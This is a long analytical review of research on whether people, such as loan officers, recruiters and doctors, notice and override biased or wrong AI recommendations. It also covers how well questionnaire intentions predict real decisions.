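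Whether Ben or Clara is the better overseer depends partly on how common bias is. If 5 of every 100 recommendations are biased, Ben overrides 4 of those 5 but also 19 of the 95 sound ones, so only 4 of his 23 overrides are warranted, compared with about a third of Clara's. The bank might still prefer Ben if discriminating against an applicant does much more harm than approving a loan that the software was right to refuse.

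Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show that a count of overrides can be a misleading measure of healthy independence. Their 240 participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars but were not dealers. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system that had examined the photographs and technical details. The advice was correct for 75% of the cars. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice. Overrides of correct advice accounted for 20.8 of those percentage points, and overrides of wrong advice accounted for the other 9.7.

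Because most of the advice was correct, the shares are needed to judge how well participants distinguished the two kinds:

H = 9.7 / 25 = 38.8%

F = 20.8 / 75 = 27.7%

d′ = −0.28 − (−0.59) ≈ 0.31

They were only slightly more likely to override wrong advice than correct advice. About 64% of their final decisions were right, and they would have done better by accepting all the advice.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether more information would help. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation for each. The fuller display reduced the share of correct advice that participants overrode from 32.2% to 22.6%, but it also reduced the share of wrong advice they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. It hardly changed d′ (from 0.31 to 0.38) but raised c from 0.31 to 0.56, so it mainly made people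 more willing to accept advice. Accuracy improved from 61.8% to 66.9% because the advice was usually correct.

The wrong advice in this experiment did not disadvantage any group of people, so the results do not measure willingness to correct bias in particular. A loan questionnaire would ideally include biased recommendations, merely inaccurate ones and sound ones. Someone who overrides the inaccurate recommendations and accepts the biased ones is attentive but either does not see the discrimination or does not object to it.

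If all the biased scenarios but none of the sound ones mention an applicant's nationality, officers can get a high d′ by overriding whenever they see a nationality. Some sound scenarios should involve immigrants whose scores are low because they have missed repayments. When officers give ratings instead of decisions, researchers can subtract each person's average for the sound scenarios from their average for the biased ones. With yes-or-no answers and only five scenarios of each kind, d′ will be imprecise for any individual. It will also be infinite for someone who overrides all five biased recommendations and some but not all of the sound ones, unless researchers slightly adjust override rates of 0% or 100%.

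Even a warranted override doesn't show whether the officer reacted to the recommendation or had already decided to approve the loan. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by asking 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients before and after seeing an AI system's advice. They then calculated how often people kept a correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong, and how often they corrected a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. They excluded cases where the person's first diagnosis matched the system's, because these don't show whether the person relied on the advice. The loan questionnaire could use the same procedure, though officers may be more inclined to defend an answer they have already given.

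### What the scores should correlate with

A measure has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant (or divergent) validity if they do not agree too closely with measures of different things. Scores for willingness to correct bias should correlate with, for example, colleagues' reports of how often an officer questions unfair recommendations, and much less with impression management or general distrust of algorithms. A score based only on biased scenarios would probably correlate too closely with general distrust, because officers like Anna would score high on both.

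In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) ran such tests on the most common trust questionnaire in AI research, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. Seven of its items express trust, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five express distrust. The 1,485 participants each watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed, either with the car apparently not slowing for a pedestrian or with the chatbot claiming that the sky is brown.

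Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two had an almost perfect negative correlation, about −0.95. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70, and a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a model with one factor. They recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust. The two-factor model still missed one of their criteria for good fit, because its error measure was 0.103 and the target was below 0.06.

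Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors may partly reflect the wording, since all the trust items are positive statements and all the distrust items are negative ones. People who agree with most statements would score high on both, which would make trust and distrust look less like opposites than they are. The loan questionnaire's reversed item, "I would let the recommendation stand", could cause the same problem.

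Scharowski and colleagues report, as evidence of validity, that trust scores correlated at 0.85 with a scale of trust in the particular situation and at 0.41 with positive emotions. They had predicted this pattern. But a correlation of 0.85 means that the two trust scales share 72% of their variation, so it is weak evidence that they measure different things.

Much of that correlation also comes from combining answers about good and bad systems. Nearly everyone gave the failing systems low ratings on both scales. Based on the averages and standard deviations, the difference between good and bad systems alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.6 for the chatbot and 0.5 for the car, even if the scales had been unrelated among people who watched the same video. The correlation is good evidence that both scales respond to an obvious failure, but much weaker evidence that they rank people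 in the same order when everyone faces the same system, which an employer comparing loan officers would need.

### Scales answered in one sitting

Participants completed all these scales in one session, and that tends to inflate correlations between scales that point in the same direction. People bring the same mood and the same habits of answering to every page. Some avoid the ends of a scale, some agree with almost anything, and some remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. Suppose that 30% of the variation in each of two scales comes from such shared influences and 70% from the traits the scales are meant to measure:

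observed correlation = 0.7 × correlation between the traits + 0.3

Two unrelated traits would then appear to correlate at 0.3, and traits with a true correlation of 0.3 would appear to correlate at 0.51. A researcher who gave officers a willingness scale and a moral courage scale in the same session could easily mistake the spurious correlation of 0.3 for evidence of convergent validity.

Spreading the scales over several days removes the effect of a passing mood but not of a lasting habit such as agreeing with everything. A better check is to measure both willingness and distrust in two ways, such as a questionnaire and colleagues' reports a month later. If the questionnaire scores for willingness and distrust correlated at 0.5, but willingness on the questionnaire correlated at only 0.2 with colleagues' reports of willingness, the bank would have little reason to treat the questionnaire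 score as a measure of willingness to correct bias.

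## What do people do when a biased recommendation is in front of them?

In a behavioural task, people decide a series of cases, each with a recommendation, while researchers record their decisions. Researchers have deliberately included discriminatory or otherwise bad recommendations in tasks about hiring, lending, workplace discipline and medicine. People's decisions usually shifted somewhat towards the recommendation, but the size of the shift depended heavily on the design of the task.

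### How far biased advice moves decisions

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports the largest of these experiments. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

Before that, 528 members of the public had acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The HR professionals earned more if a chosen applicant had got more sums right (€6.00 on average), and the banking professionals earned more if a chosen applicant had repaid more (€4.40).

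About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI, which predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI, which also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals followed both systems equally often, but neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion.

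The AI's influence was weak, but it changed who benefited. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by a biased AI. The results support this, but because adherence was so low, the professionals' decisions probably reflected only part of the AI's preference for men. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either system, which shows that they also discarded most of the AI's useful advice.

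*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that biased recommendations had a much stronger influence on 528 American adults recruited through Prolific. The researchers did not select participants for hiring experience, so this was not a study of professionals. In each trial, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three men to interview. Four applicants were similarly qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth clearly lacked the qualifications. Names and memberships of student and cultural associations signalled each applicant's race.

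The researchers simulated the AI's advice. For moderate bias, they tested three real language models on the résumés and copied the rates at which these preferred White applicants, or reversed them. Severely biased advice always recommended one group and never the other. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager:

| Advice | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants did |
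|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% (no preference) | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias in about one in ten trials for these jobs and about one in seven for low-status jobs such as housekeeper.

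The 90% figure is less striking than it sounds because the task made the advice very easy to follow. Participants had to fill three places from four equally good applicants, and the AI's advice gave them a way to choose. Wilson and colleagues excluded trials in which participants picked the unqualified applicant, so every remaining choice favoured one group by two to one. Each participant also saw only two sets of biased advice, which gave them little basis for telling a prejudiced system from a coincidence.

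Without advice, each qualified applicant had about a 75% chance of an interview. When severely biased advice favoured White applicants, the chance was about 95% for them and 55% for the others. The change looks smaller in these terms than as a jump from 49% to 90%, but it would still seriously disadvantage the other applicants in a real job search.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why the recommendations influenced participants so much more in one than in the other. Gaudeul and colleagues studied professionals, warned them about the generic AI, and showed them pairs of applicants who often differed in education or income. Any of these could have made the participants more independent of the recommendations.

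### Strict advice about discipline

In *Fired by an algorithm?*, Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022) asked whether people would oppose an algorithm that punished employees too harshly. Their 76 participants were final-year students of human resource management who had completed six months of apprenticeship but were not yet professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 31 of them to judge five disciplinary cases alone. The other 45 saw suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an app that had learnt from more than 1,000 real cases.

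Students chose a penalty from 0 to 4, where 0 was no consequence, 1 verbal counselling, 2 a written warning, 3 suspension with an improvement plan and 4 dismissal. Six HR experts had judged the same cases beforehand:

| Case | Experts | Algorithm | Students without advice (average) | Students with advice (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fifteen minutes late, first time | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
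| 2. Twenty minutes late, second time in three months | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.55 |
| 3. Stole $150, confirmed | 4 | 4 | 3.29 | 3.90 |
| 4. Discrimination or racism, confirmed | 3 | 4 | 3.02 | 3.74 |
| 5. Sexual harassment, accused but not confirmed | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.03 |

Students who were given advice were significantly harsher in all five cases. Bartosiak and Modlinski conclude that the students "did not oppose a biased algorithm" and call this "algorithmic conformism". The experts' column makes that conclusion much less secure.

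In case 3, the algorithm and the experts agreed on dismissal. A student who followed the algorithm also followed the experts, so the case can't show conformity with biased advice.

Case 5 matters most because its effect (2.70 points) is larger than the other four cases' effects combined (2.27). Students were far more lenient than the experts without advice, but their average penalty almost matched the experts' when they had it. If the experts' penalty is the right standard, the supposedly biased advice corrected a large error.

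The median answer with advice was 4, though, so at least half of these students chose dismissal, and milder answers from the rest brought the average down to 3.03. The typical student therefore chose a harsher penalty than the experts' suspension. Dismissal is still only one step from suspension on this scale, while the typical answer without advice, no consequence, is three steps away.

The experts may also be the wrong standard for this case. The employer was still investigating the accusation, and the experts may have meant a temporary suspension until the investigation ended. But the scale combined suspension with an improvement plan, which presumes that the employee has done something wrong. Students who chose no consequence may have been refusing to punish an unproven offence. On that view, the advice led many students to dismiss a man who might be innocent, which is worse than anything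 else in the experiment. But Bartosiak and Modlinski can't use the experts' judgment to show that the algorithm was too strict and then reject it in the one case with a dramatic effect.

That leaves cases 1, 2 and 4 as the clearest evidence for their conclusion. In these cases, the students' average penalties were 0.17 points away from the experts' without advice and 0.71 points away with it, so the advice misled them by roughly half a step on a five-step scale.

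Even this shift may not be due to the algorithm. No group received the same suggestions from a human, so students might have moved just as far towards any suggestion. Agreeing was also easier than disagreeing, because students with advice had to enter a penalty only if they rejected the suggestion. They spent an average of 104 seconds on the task, compared with 133 seconds for students without advice.

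The experiment also provides little evidence about discrimination. The algorithm's suggestions were harsh for both men and women, and every case involved a different offence, so a student who accepted the suggestions was not accepting worse treatment of one group.

### Noticing the bias and acting on it

People can reject discriminatory advice on purpose only if they notice the discrimination. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) tested whether people notice it when nobody points it out. Their 260 participants were laypeople in German-speaking countries, and 78.5% had no experience in human resources.

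Each participant reviewed 16 male applicants, eight for a management job and eight for a software job. Participants saw each applicant's photo, name, age, qualifications and a suitability score, which they could change. For half the participants, the two applicants in each round with Turkish names scored 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never reached the final selection.

At the end, the researchers asked whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants. Of the 130 people who had seen biased scores, 54 (41.5%) said yes, as did 15 (11.5%) of the 130 who had seen fair scores. This suggests that some of the 54 were guessing too. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach acknowledge that people may also have said yes because it seemed the better answer. The true detection rate may therefore be lower than 41.5%, even though the question practically named the bias.

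Participants made slightly more changes to the scores when the scores were biased. Across the whole sample, they tended to raise Turkish applicants' scores and lower German applicants' scores. But those who made more changes were no more likely to report bias. Some may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without seeing a pattern. If so, a log of their decisions would include warranted overrides even though they could not have said what was wrong with the algorithm.

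The article's abstract states that relying less on the algorithm led people to notice the bias more. Only one of the two measures of reliance fits this claim. People who were dissatisfied with the final selection did report bias more often, but the researchers asked about bias afterwards, so it's unclear whether people noticed the bias or became dissatisfied first.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also report that people with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias. The evidence for this is thin. The analysis included all 260 participants, half of whom had no such bias to notice. Its statistical model classified 73.5% of people correctly, the same percentage as simply predicting that nobody would report any bias in favour of Germans.

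Knowing about a bias doesn't guarantee that people will resist it either. Gaudeul and colleagues told professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them separate grades for each applicant's gender and nationality. The professionals still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one.

Money may be one reason. Professionals who wanted the highest payment had a reason to accept the generic AI's discrimination because it predicted performance more accurately (about 91%, against 85% for the fair AI), although Gaudeul and colleagues did not test either system on a separate group of applicants. In later interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment, participants saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Indifference could also explain the result, since people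 who hardly follow any AI have little reason to distinguish between two of them.

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, thinking poorly of the AI's recommendations did little to protect participants from their influence. Participants rated the quality and importance of the recommendations after the hiring task. When the AI was severely biased against White applicants, participants who rated the quality as poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs than without advice.

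The pattern was different among people who called the advice unimportant. Severely biased advice changed their choices by only 4 points on average when it matched racial stereotypes about job status, but by 49 when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias is more obvious when it follows a familiar stereotype. This is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory. People also rated the advice after making their decisions, and rated all of it together, so someone could have followed a recommendation and thought less of it later. Still, people who criticise an AI's advice afterwards may well have followed it.

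Wilson and colleagues also tried to make people more alert by having half of the participants start with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with words about social status. This group chose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job up to 13 points more often than people who took the test afterwards. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Test scores didn't predict decisions, so participants may simply have realized from the test that the study was about race.

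### More overrides or better overrides

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) reports an experiment that casts doubt on whether people who know about a bias can respond to it sensibly. Scenario questionnaires often point out the bias on the assumption that they can.

Six hundred laypeople read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning a bonus of 5 pence for each correct answer. An AI gave a recommendation for each one and was right about eight of the 14. Its six errors all matched gender stereotypes, as it labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

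All three groups saw the same recommendations. One group saw nothing else, while the other two also saw highlighted words that had supposedly driven the recommendations. These words were relevant to the job in one group, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and linked to gender in the other, such as "husband" or "wife".

*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga from the University of Texas, reports that people whose explanations showed gendered words overrode recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often than those whose explanations showed job-related words. They overrode both correct and incorrect recommendations. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 58.0% with gendered words and 56.9% with job-related words, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 57.1%.

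The gendered words did make the errors more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers but only 22% of the male ones, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered words, the gap shrank to about 10 points because participants made fewer of these mistakes about women and more about men.

Whether this counts as correcting bias depends on the aim. An employer who wants errors to fall equally on men and women would see an improvement, but someone who wants each person judged correctly would not. A log of overrides would look encouraging either way, because more people rejected an AI that appeared to use gender.

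Similarly, perceived fairness predicted how often people overrode the AI, but not whether they overrode the right recommendations. People who considered the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who considered it most fair, but the ratio of correct to incorrect overrides was the same.

Loan officers who override whenever nationality has lowered a score could easily make the same mistake. Knowing that a system uses a factor it shouldn't is a reason to check the case, but it doesn't determine what the decision should be.

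*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, a 2026 experiment on parole decisions, reports somewhat better results for explanations based on explicit fairness criteria. These explanations slightly improved performance but had no significant effect on automation bias. They may also shift people's decisions towards the designers' idea of fairness, so designers who choose a poor criterion could spread it.

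Doctors were much better at recognising dangerous advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), although the problem there was medical error, not discrimination. In the study, 38 practising intensive-care doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse.

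The doctors chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their minds. The recommended doses were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for two.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. That gives a signal detection d′ of about 1.5, compared with about 0.3 for the used-car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. The comparison somewhat overstates the doctors' advantage, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had already chosen their own doses, which they could compare with the advice.

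Festor and colleagues' abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice and 29% for safe advice. The 92% includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, but the 29% doesn't, even though doctors also asked for one after 36% of safe recommendations. Counting only rejections gives a better comparison, 83% for unsafe advice against 29% for safe advice.

Festor and colleagues measured "stopping" hypothetically, by asking the doctors whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. The doctors' actual prescriptions were less reassuring. The doctors changed their doses after 46% of all recommendations. Relative to the distance between their first dose and the AI's, they moved about as far towards unsafe advice as towards safe advice, so a doctor can reject an extreme dose and still move towards it.

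The nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to persuade each doctor to accept one of the two unsafe recommendations. Only two of the 38 switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it, and both were junior. However, an actor playing a nurse exerts much milder pressure than a manager who decides on promotions.

### How the tasks compare with scenario questionnaires

These experiments have some of the same weaknesses as questionnaires. The participants knew they were in a study, and most of the cases were invented. Nobody risked a career by overriding the software, and nobody lost a job or received the wrong drug. Gaudeul and colleagues' applicants were real people with money at stake, but a successful applicant earned only about €4.30.

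The main advantage of the tasks is that people often have to find the problem themselves. How much help they get varies widely:

| Experiment | Participants | How they could learn of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 HR and banking professionals | The researchers told them that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | 600 laypeople | Highlighted words suggested it to one group |
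| Wilson and colleagues | 528 US adults, not selected for hiring experience | By noticing whom the AI recommended |
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | 260 laypeople | By comparing the scores of equally qualified applicants |
| Bartosiak and Modlinski | 76 final-year HR students | By judging that a penalty was too harsh |
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive-care doctors | By comparing the AI's doses with their own |

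Neither of the two studies of professionals shows how often they notice discrimination that nobody has mentioned, because Gaudeul and colleagues disclosed the discrimination and Festor and colleagues' doctors faced none. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* reports more encouraging data from real recruiters at Jobindex. The candidates they picked from the software's recommendations scored higher for gender fairness than the recommendations alone (0.79, against at most 0.70). The higher score doesn't show that the recruiters had noticed a bias or meant to correct it.

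Experiments also let researchers see what people decide without advice. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants had no racial preference when they decided alone, so the preference they later showed came from the advice. Researchers could add the same comparison to a questionnaire by giving some respondents the application without the recommendation.

Behavioural tasks also take more effort than questionnaires. Checking sixteen applicants' qualifications against their scores requires more time and attention than agreeing with "I would check the scores". Tasks are therefore more likely to reveal carelessness, but they can also exaggerate it if participants check less for a small payment than they would at work.

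Questionnaires can cover a wider range of actions than these tasks. In most of the tasks, participants could only accept the advice or decide otherwise, and couldn't ask the software team for an explanation or report the system to a regulator. In the study by Festor and colleagues, doctors could also request a senior opinion, and juniors did this much more often than seniors (70% against 28%). Without that option, the study would not have recorded the juniors' caution.

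## How well do stated intentions predict what people do?

A loan officer who answers "I would approve this loan" on a questionnaire may still refuse a similar loan at work. The difference between what people say they would do and what they do is called the intention-behaviour gap, and it covers two problems. First, fewer people may act than said they would. Second, those who said they would act may be no more likely to do so than those who said they wouldn't. The first problem matters more if a bank wants to know how many biased refusals its officers will correct, and the second if it wants to know which officers need training.

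### Two kinds of gap

Suppose a bank asks 100 loan officers whether they would override a biased recommendation, and later records what each of them does with one. All the numbers are invented:

| | Overrode | Did not override | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Said they would not | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

As a forecast of the total, the questionnaire is poor, because 80 officers said they would override and only 30 did. It is better at telling officers apart. Of those who said they would, 35% did (28 of 80), compared with 10% of those who said they wouldn't (2 of 20). The correlation between two yes-or-no answers is called phi:

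phi = (28 × 18 − 52 × 2) / √(80 × 20 × 30 × 70) ≈ 0.22

This phi is low, but the totals limit how high it could be. Because 80 officers promised an override and only 30 officers overrode, at least 50 must have broken their promise. Phi would have been only 0.33 even if all 30 overrides had come from officers who promised one.

Stated intentions can also match the total number of overrides without predicting which officers override. Suppose 30 officers say they would override, 70 say they wouldn't, and 30% of each group do. Thirty officers said they would override and 30 did, so the totals match. But phi is zero, and the bank would do just as well choosing officers for training at random.

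A gap in the totals is less of a problem, because the bank can correct for it. If 120 of 200 officers in another region said they would override, the bank could expect about 42 of them (35%) to do so, plus 8 of the other 80 (10%). This correction works only while conditions stay the same. A new rule requiring a two-page report for each override, for example, could make the 35% rate useless for prediction.

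According to Prestwich et al. (2015), Orbell and Sheeran split people into the same four groups in 1998 to find out where the inconsistency comes from. In the invented table, it comes almost entirely from the 52 officers who meant to override and didn't. Real figures for other kinds of behaviour are less extreme. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of swine flu vaccination in Hong Kong, reports Sheeran's finding that about 47% of people who intended to act failed to do so. The figure for the invented officers is 65%.

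### How noise hides a relationship

A low correlation between intentions and actions may also come from poor measurement. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Suppose the true correlation between officers' willingness to override and their general tendency to do it is 0.5. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, but the bank observes only one decision per officer. A single decision depends on how busy the officer was that day and what else was in the file, so its reliability might be only 0.3:

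0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.26

When squared, the true correlation corresponds to 25% of the variation and the observed one to about 7%. Improving the questionnaire would hardly help, since even a perfectly reliable one would raise the observed correlation only to 0.27. Averaging ten decisions, each as reliable as the first, would help much more, because the average would have a reliability of about 0.81 and the observed correlation would rise to 0.43.

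Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the corrected figure applies only to error-free measurements, which nobody has. A bank that wants to predict one officer's next decision has to use the uncorrected correlation of 0.26.

Random noise can't explain the other gap. If all 100 officers had ignored their intentions and tossed a coin, about 50 would have overridden the recommendation, but only 30 did. Something must have made them reluctant to override it.

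### Intentions and behaviour outside AI

Psychologists have studied the link between intentions and behaviour for about 50 years, and much of their research concerns exercise, diet and other health behaviours. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combines six meta-analyses of studies that measured intentions first and behaviour later. The average correlation across 465 studies was 0.42, which means that intentions accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

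Part of that correlation reflects habit. For example, people who exercised last month are more likely to intend to exercise next month, and more likely to do it. In the 239 studies that took past behaviour into account, the correlation fell to 0.22, which Conner and Norman still class as a medium to large effect for a correlation of this kind. But if a bank already knows which officers have overridden recommendations, a questionnaire would probably improve its predictions less than one would expect from a correlation of 0.42.

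A correlation also doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed people's intentions, as training courses try to do. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* makes this point about the whole field. The main evidence comes from *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006), which collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment, such as a persuasive message, that significantly strengthened their intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. If the scores follow bell curves, the average treated person had stronger intentions than about 75% of the comparison group and scored higher on behaviour than about 64%.

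The true effect of intentions may be larger or smaller than this comparison suggests. It may be larger because Webb and Sheeran included only experiments in which the change in intentions was statistically significant. Experiments that overestimated this change by luck were more likely to qualify, so 0.66 may be somewhat too high. But Conner and Norman report that in 15 further experiments, behaviour changed by 0.20 even though intentions hardly moved (0.07). Some of the 0.36 therefore probably came from other effects of the treatments, such as greater confidence, which would make the effect of intentions smaller. Experiments that changed intentions more did tend to change behaviour more (r = 0.57), as one would expect if intentions matter.

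Later reviews found a similar pattern, although the size of the loss varied:

| Review | Experiments | Change in intentions (d) | Change in behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, various behaviours | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and others, physical activity or healthy eating | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

If overriding resembles these behaviours, a bank that evaluates a training course only by questionnaire will overestimate how much the course changes decisions. But the resemblance is loose, because people exercise mainly for their own benefit and choose when to start, while an officer overrides on behalf of a stranger, and only when the software produces a bad recommendation.

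### When intentions predict better

Correlations vary widely around the average of 0.42, and Conner and Norman review the reasons. The most consistent factor is how stable an intention is over time. In a study by Conner and Godin, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and at 0.27 among people whose intentions fluctuated. An officer who fills in a questionnaire in January may not meet a clearly biased refusal until June, and the January score is of little use if the officer's intentions have changed by then.

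Intentions also predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult or conflicts with another goal. In research on physical activity, goal conflict weakened the link between intention and behaviour in six of nine tests. Officers who intend to correct biased refusals usually also intend to clear their queue by the end of the day, and a questionnaire that asks only about the first intention will miss the conflict.

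People act on their intentions more often when they feel morally obliged to act or expect to regret not acting. This is mildly encouraging for a questionnaire about discrimination, because officers are more likely to see a moral issue in discrimination than in skipping exercise. It also suggests asking officers how much they would regret letting a biased refusal stand.

However, such a question could change the behaviour it is meant to predict. In studies of sports centre use and cervical screening, asking people about regret altered the relationship between their intentions and later changes in behaviour. A bank that gave its officers a questionnaire about bias and then watched their decisions might partly be observing the effect of the questionnaire.

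### Reporting wrongdoing, imagined and real

Whistleblowing resembles challenging an algorithm more than exercise does, since an employee objects to something at work and may suffer for it. Whistleblowing researchers also rely heavily on hypothetical dilemmas, because real whistleblowers are hard to find. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with the intention to report than with actual reporting.

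Measurement may partly explain why personality and workplace correlate less strongly with actual reporting of wrongdoing than with intentions to report it, so the difference doesn't establish that they matter less once the wrongdoing is real. Asking about values, the employer and intentions in one sitting inflates the correlations with intentions. Whether a person reported one particular incident is a single noisy event, which lowers the correlations with actual reporting. These correlations also don't show how many people who intended to report went on to do so.

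*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) compared imagined and real decisions within one survey of 1,416 employees of companies in China, Germany and Russia. Nearly one in five had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current workplace, and Oelrich asked them whether they had reported it. The others imagined observing such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

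To compare the groups, Oelrich scored a real report as 5 and a failure to report as 1. The average was 2.70 for real decisions and 3.35 for imagined ones. The 2.70 average means that 42.5% of those who faced a real decision reported their suspicion, because (2.70 − 1) / 4 = 0.425. The 3.35 average can't be converted to a percentage this way, because employees who imagined the decision could also be undecided, which scored 3. Oelrich found a significant difference in the same direction when he reduced both sets of answers to yes or no, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

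The two groups were also different people, so the survey can't show whether those who say they would report a crime are the ones who do. The employees in the real cases suspected a crime, while the others imagined observing one, so some of those who stayed silent may have been less sure of the facts.

### Can a hypothetical case stand in for a real one?

Critics of scenario research argue that respondents answer in comfort and without consequences, so the results may not apply to real decisions. The classic evidence is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s. People who heard the experiment described predicted far more defiance than Milgram observed among participants who believed they were giving someone electric shocks.

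Oelrich argues that scenarios are adequate for finding out which influences matter, although they may misrepresent how much each one matters. In both the real and the imagined cases in his survey, fear of retaliation was associated with less reporting, and compliance measures, such as a code of conduct or training, were associated with more. An employee's gender, rank and years at the company made no detectable difference in either kind of case.

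He also concludes that people underestimate these influences when they imagine the situation. Each extra point of fear on a five-point scale went with 0.32 points less reporting in the real cases, but only 0.08 points less in the imagined ones. Each additional compliance measure went with 0.59 points more reporting in the real cases and 0.30 points more in the imagined ones.

The scoring exaggerates this contrast. Since every real decision counted as either 1 or 5, the real scores were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.98 against 1.14, and that alone makes the figures larger. In standard deviations, the differences shrink:

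| Influence | Effect in real cases | Effect in imagined cases |
|---|---|---|
| One more point of fear | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| One more compliance measure | +0.30 | +0.26 |

Compliance measures mattered about equally in the real and imagined cases. Fear still mattered roughly twice as much in the real cases, but that comparison is weakened because employees described their fear after the event, and those who had stayed silent had a reason to remember being afraid. When Oelrich compared the real decisions only with the most definite imagined ones ("very likely" and "very unlikely"), the effect of fear no longer differed significantly.

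The survey therefore supports the defence of scenarios better than it supports the claim about underestimated effects. This suggests that the bank could trust the loan questionnaire's finding that a two-page report discourages overrides. But the bank shouldn't assume that the real effect matches the 1.25 points in the earlier example, or use the average score to predict how many officers will override.

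How well a hypothetical answer predicts behaviour probably depends on what the scenario leaves out. An officer who has approved thousands of loans can imagine ticking a box accurately enough, but may be much worse at imagining an argument with a manager. Scenarios should be most accurate when the act is familiar, easy and private, and when the problem is as obvious at work as it is on paper. Bias in a recommendation is often less obvious at work, and the other conditions may not hold either.

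### Recruiters who trusted the expert and followed the algorithm

Some studies of algorithmic advice record both what people think of the advice and what they do with it. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, tested 694 people in France who helped select staff at their companies. About half had at least three years' recruitment experience, and 63% had never used an algorithm to recruit.

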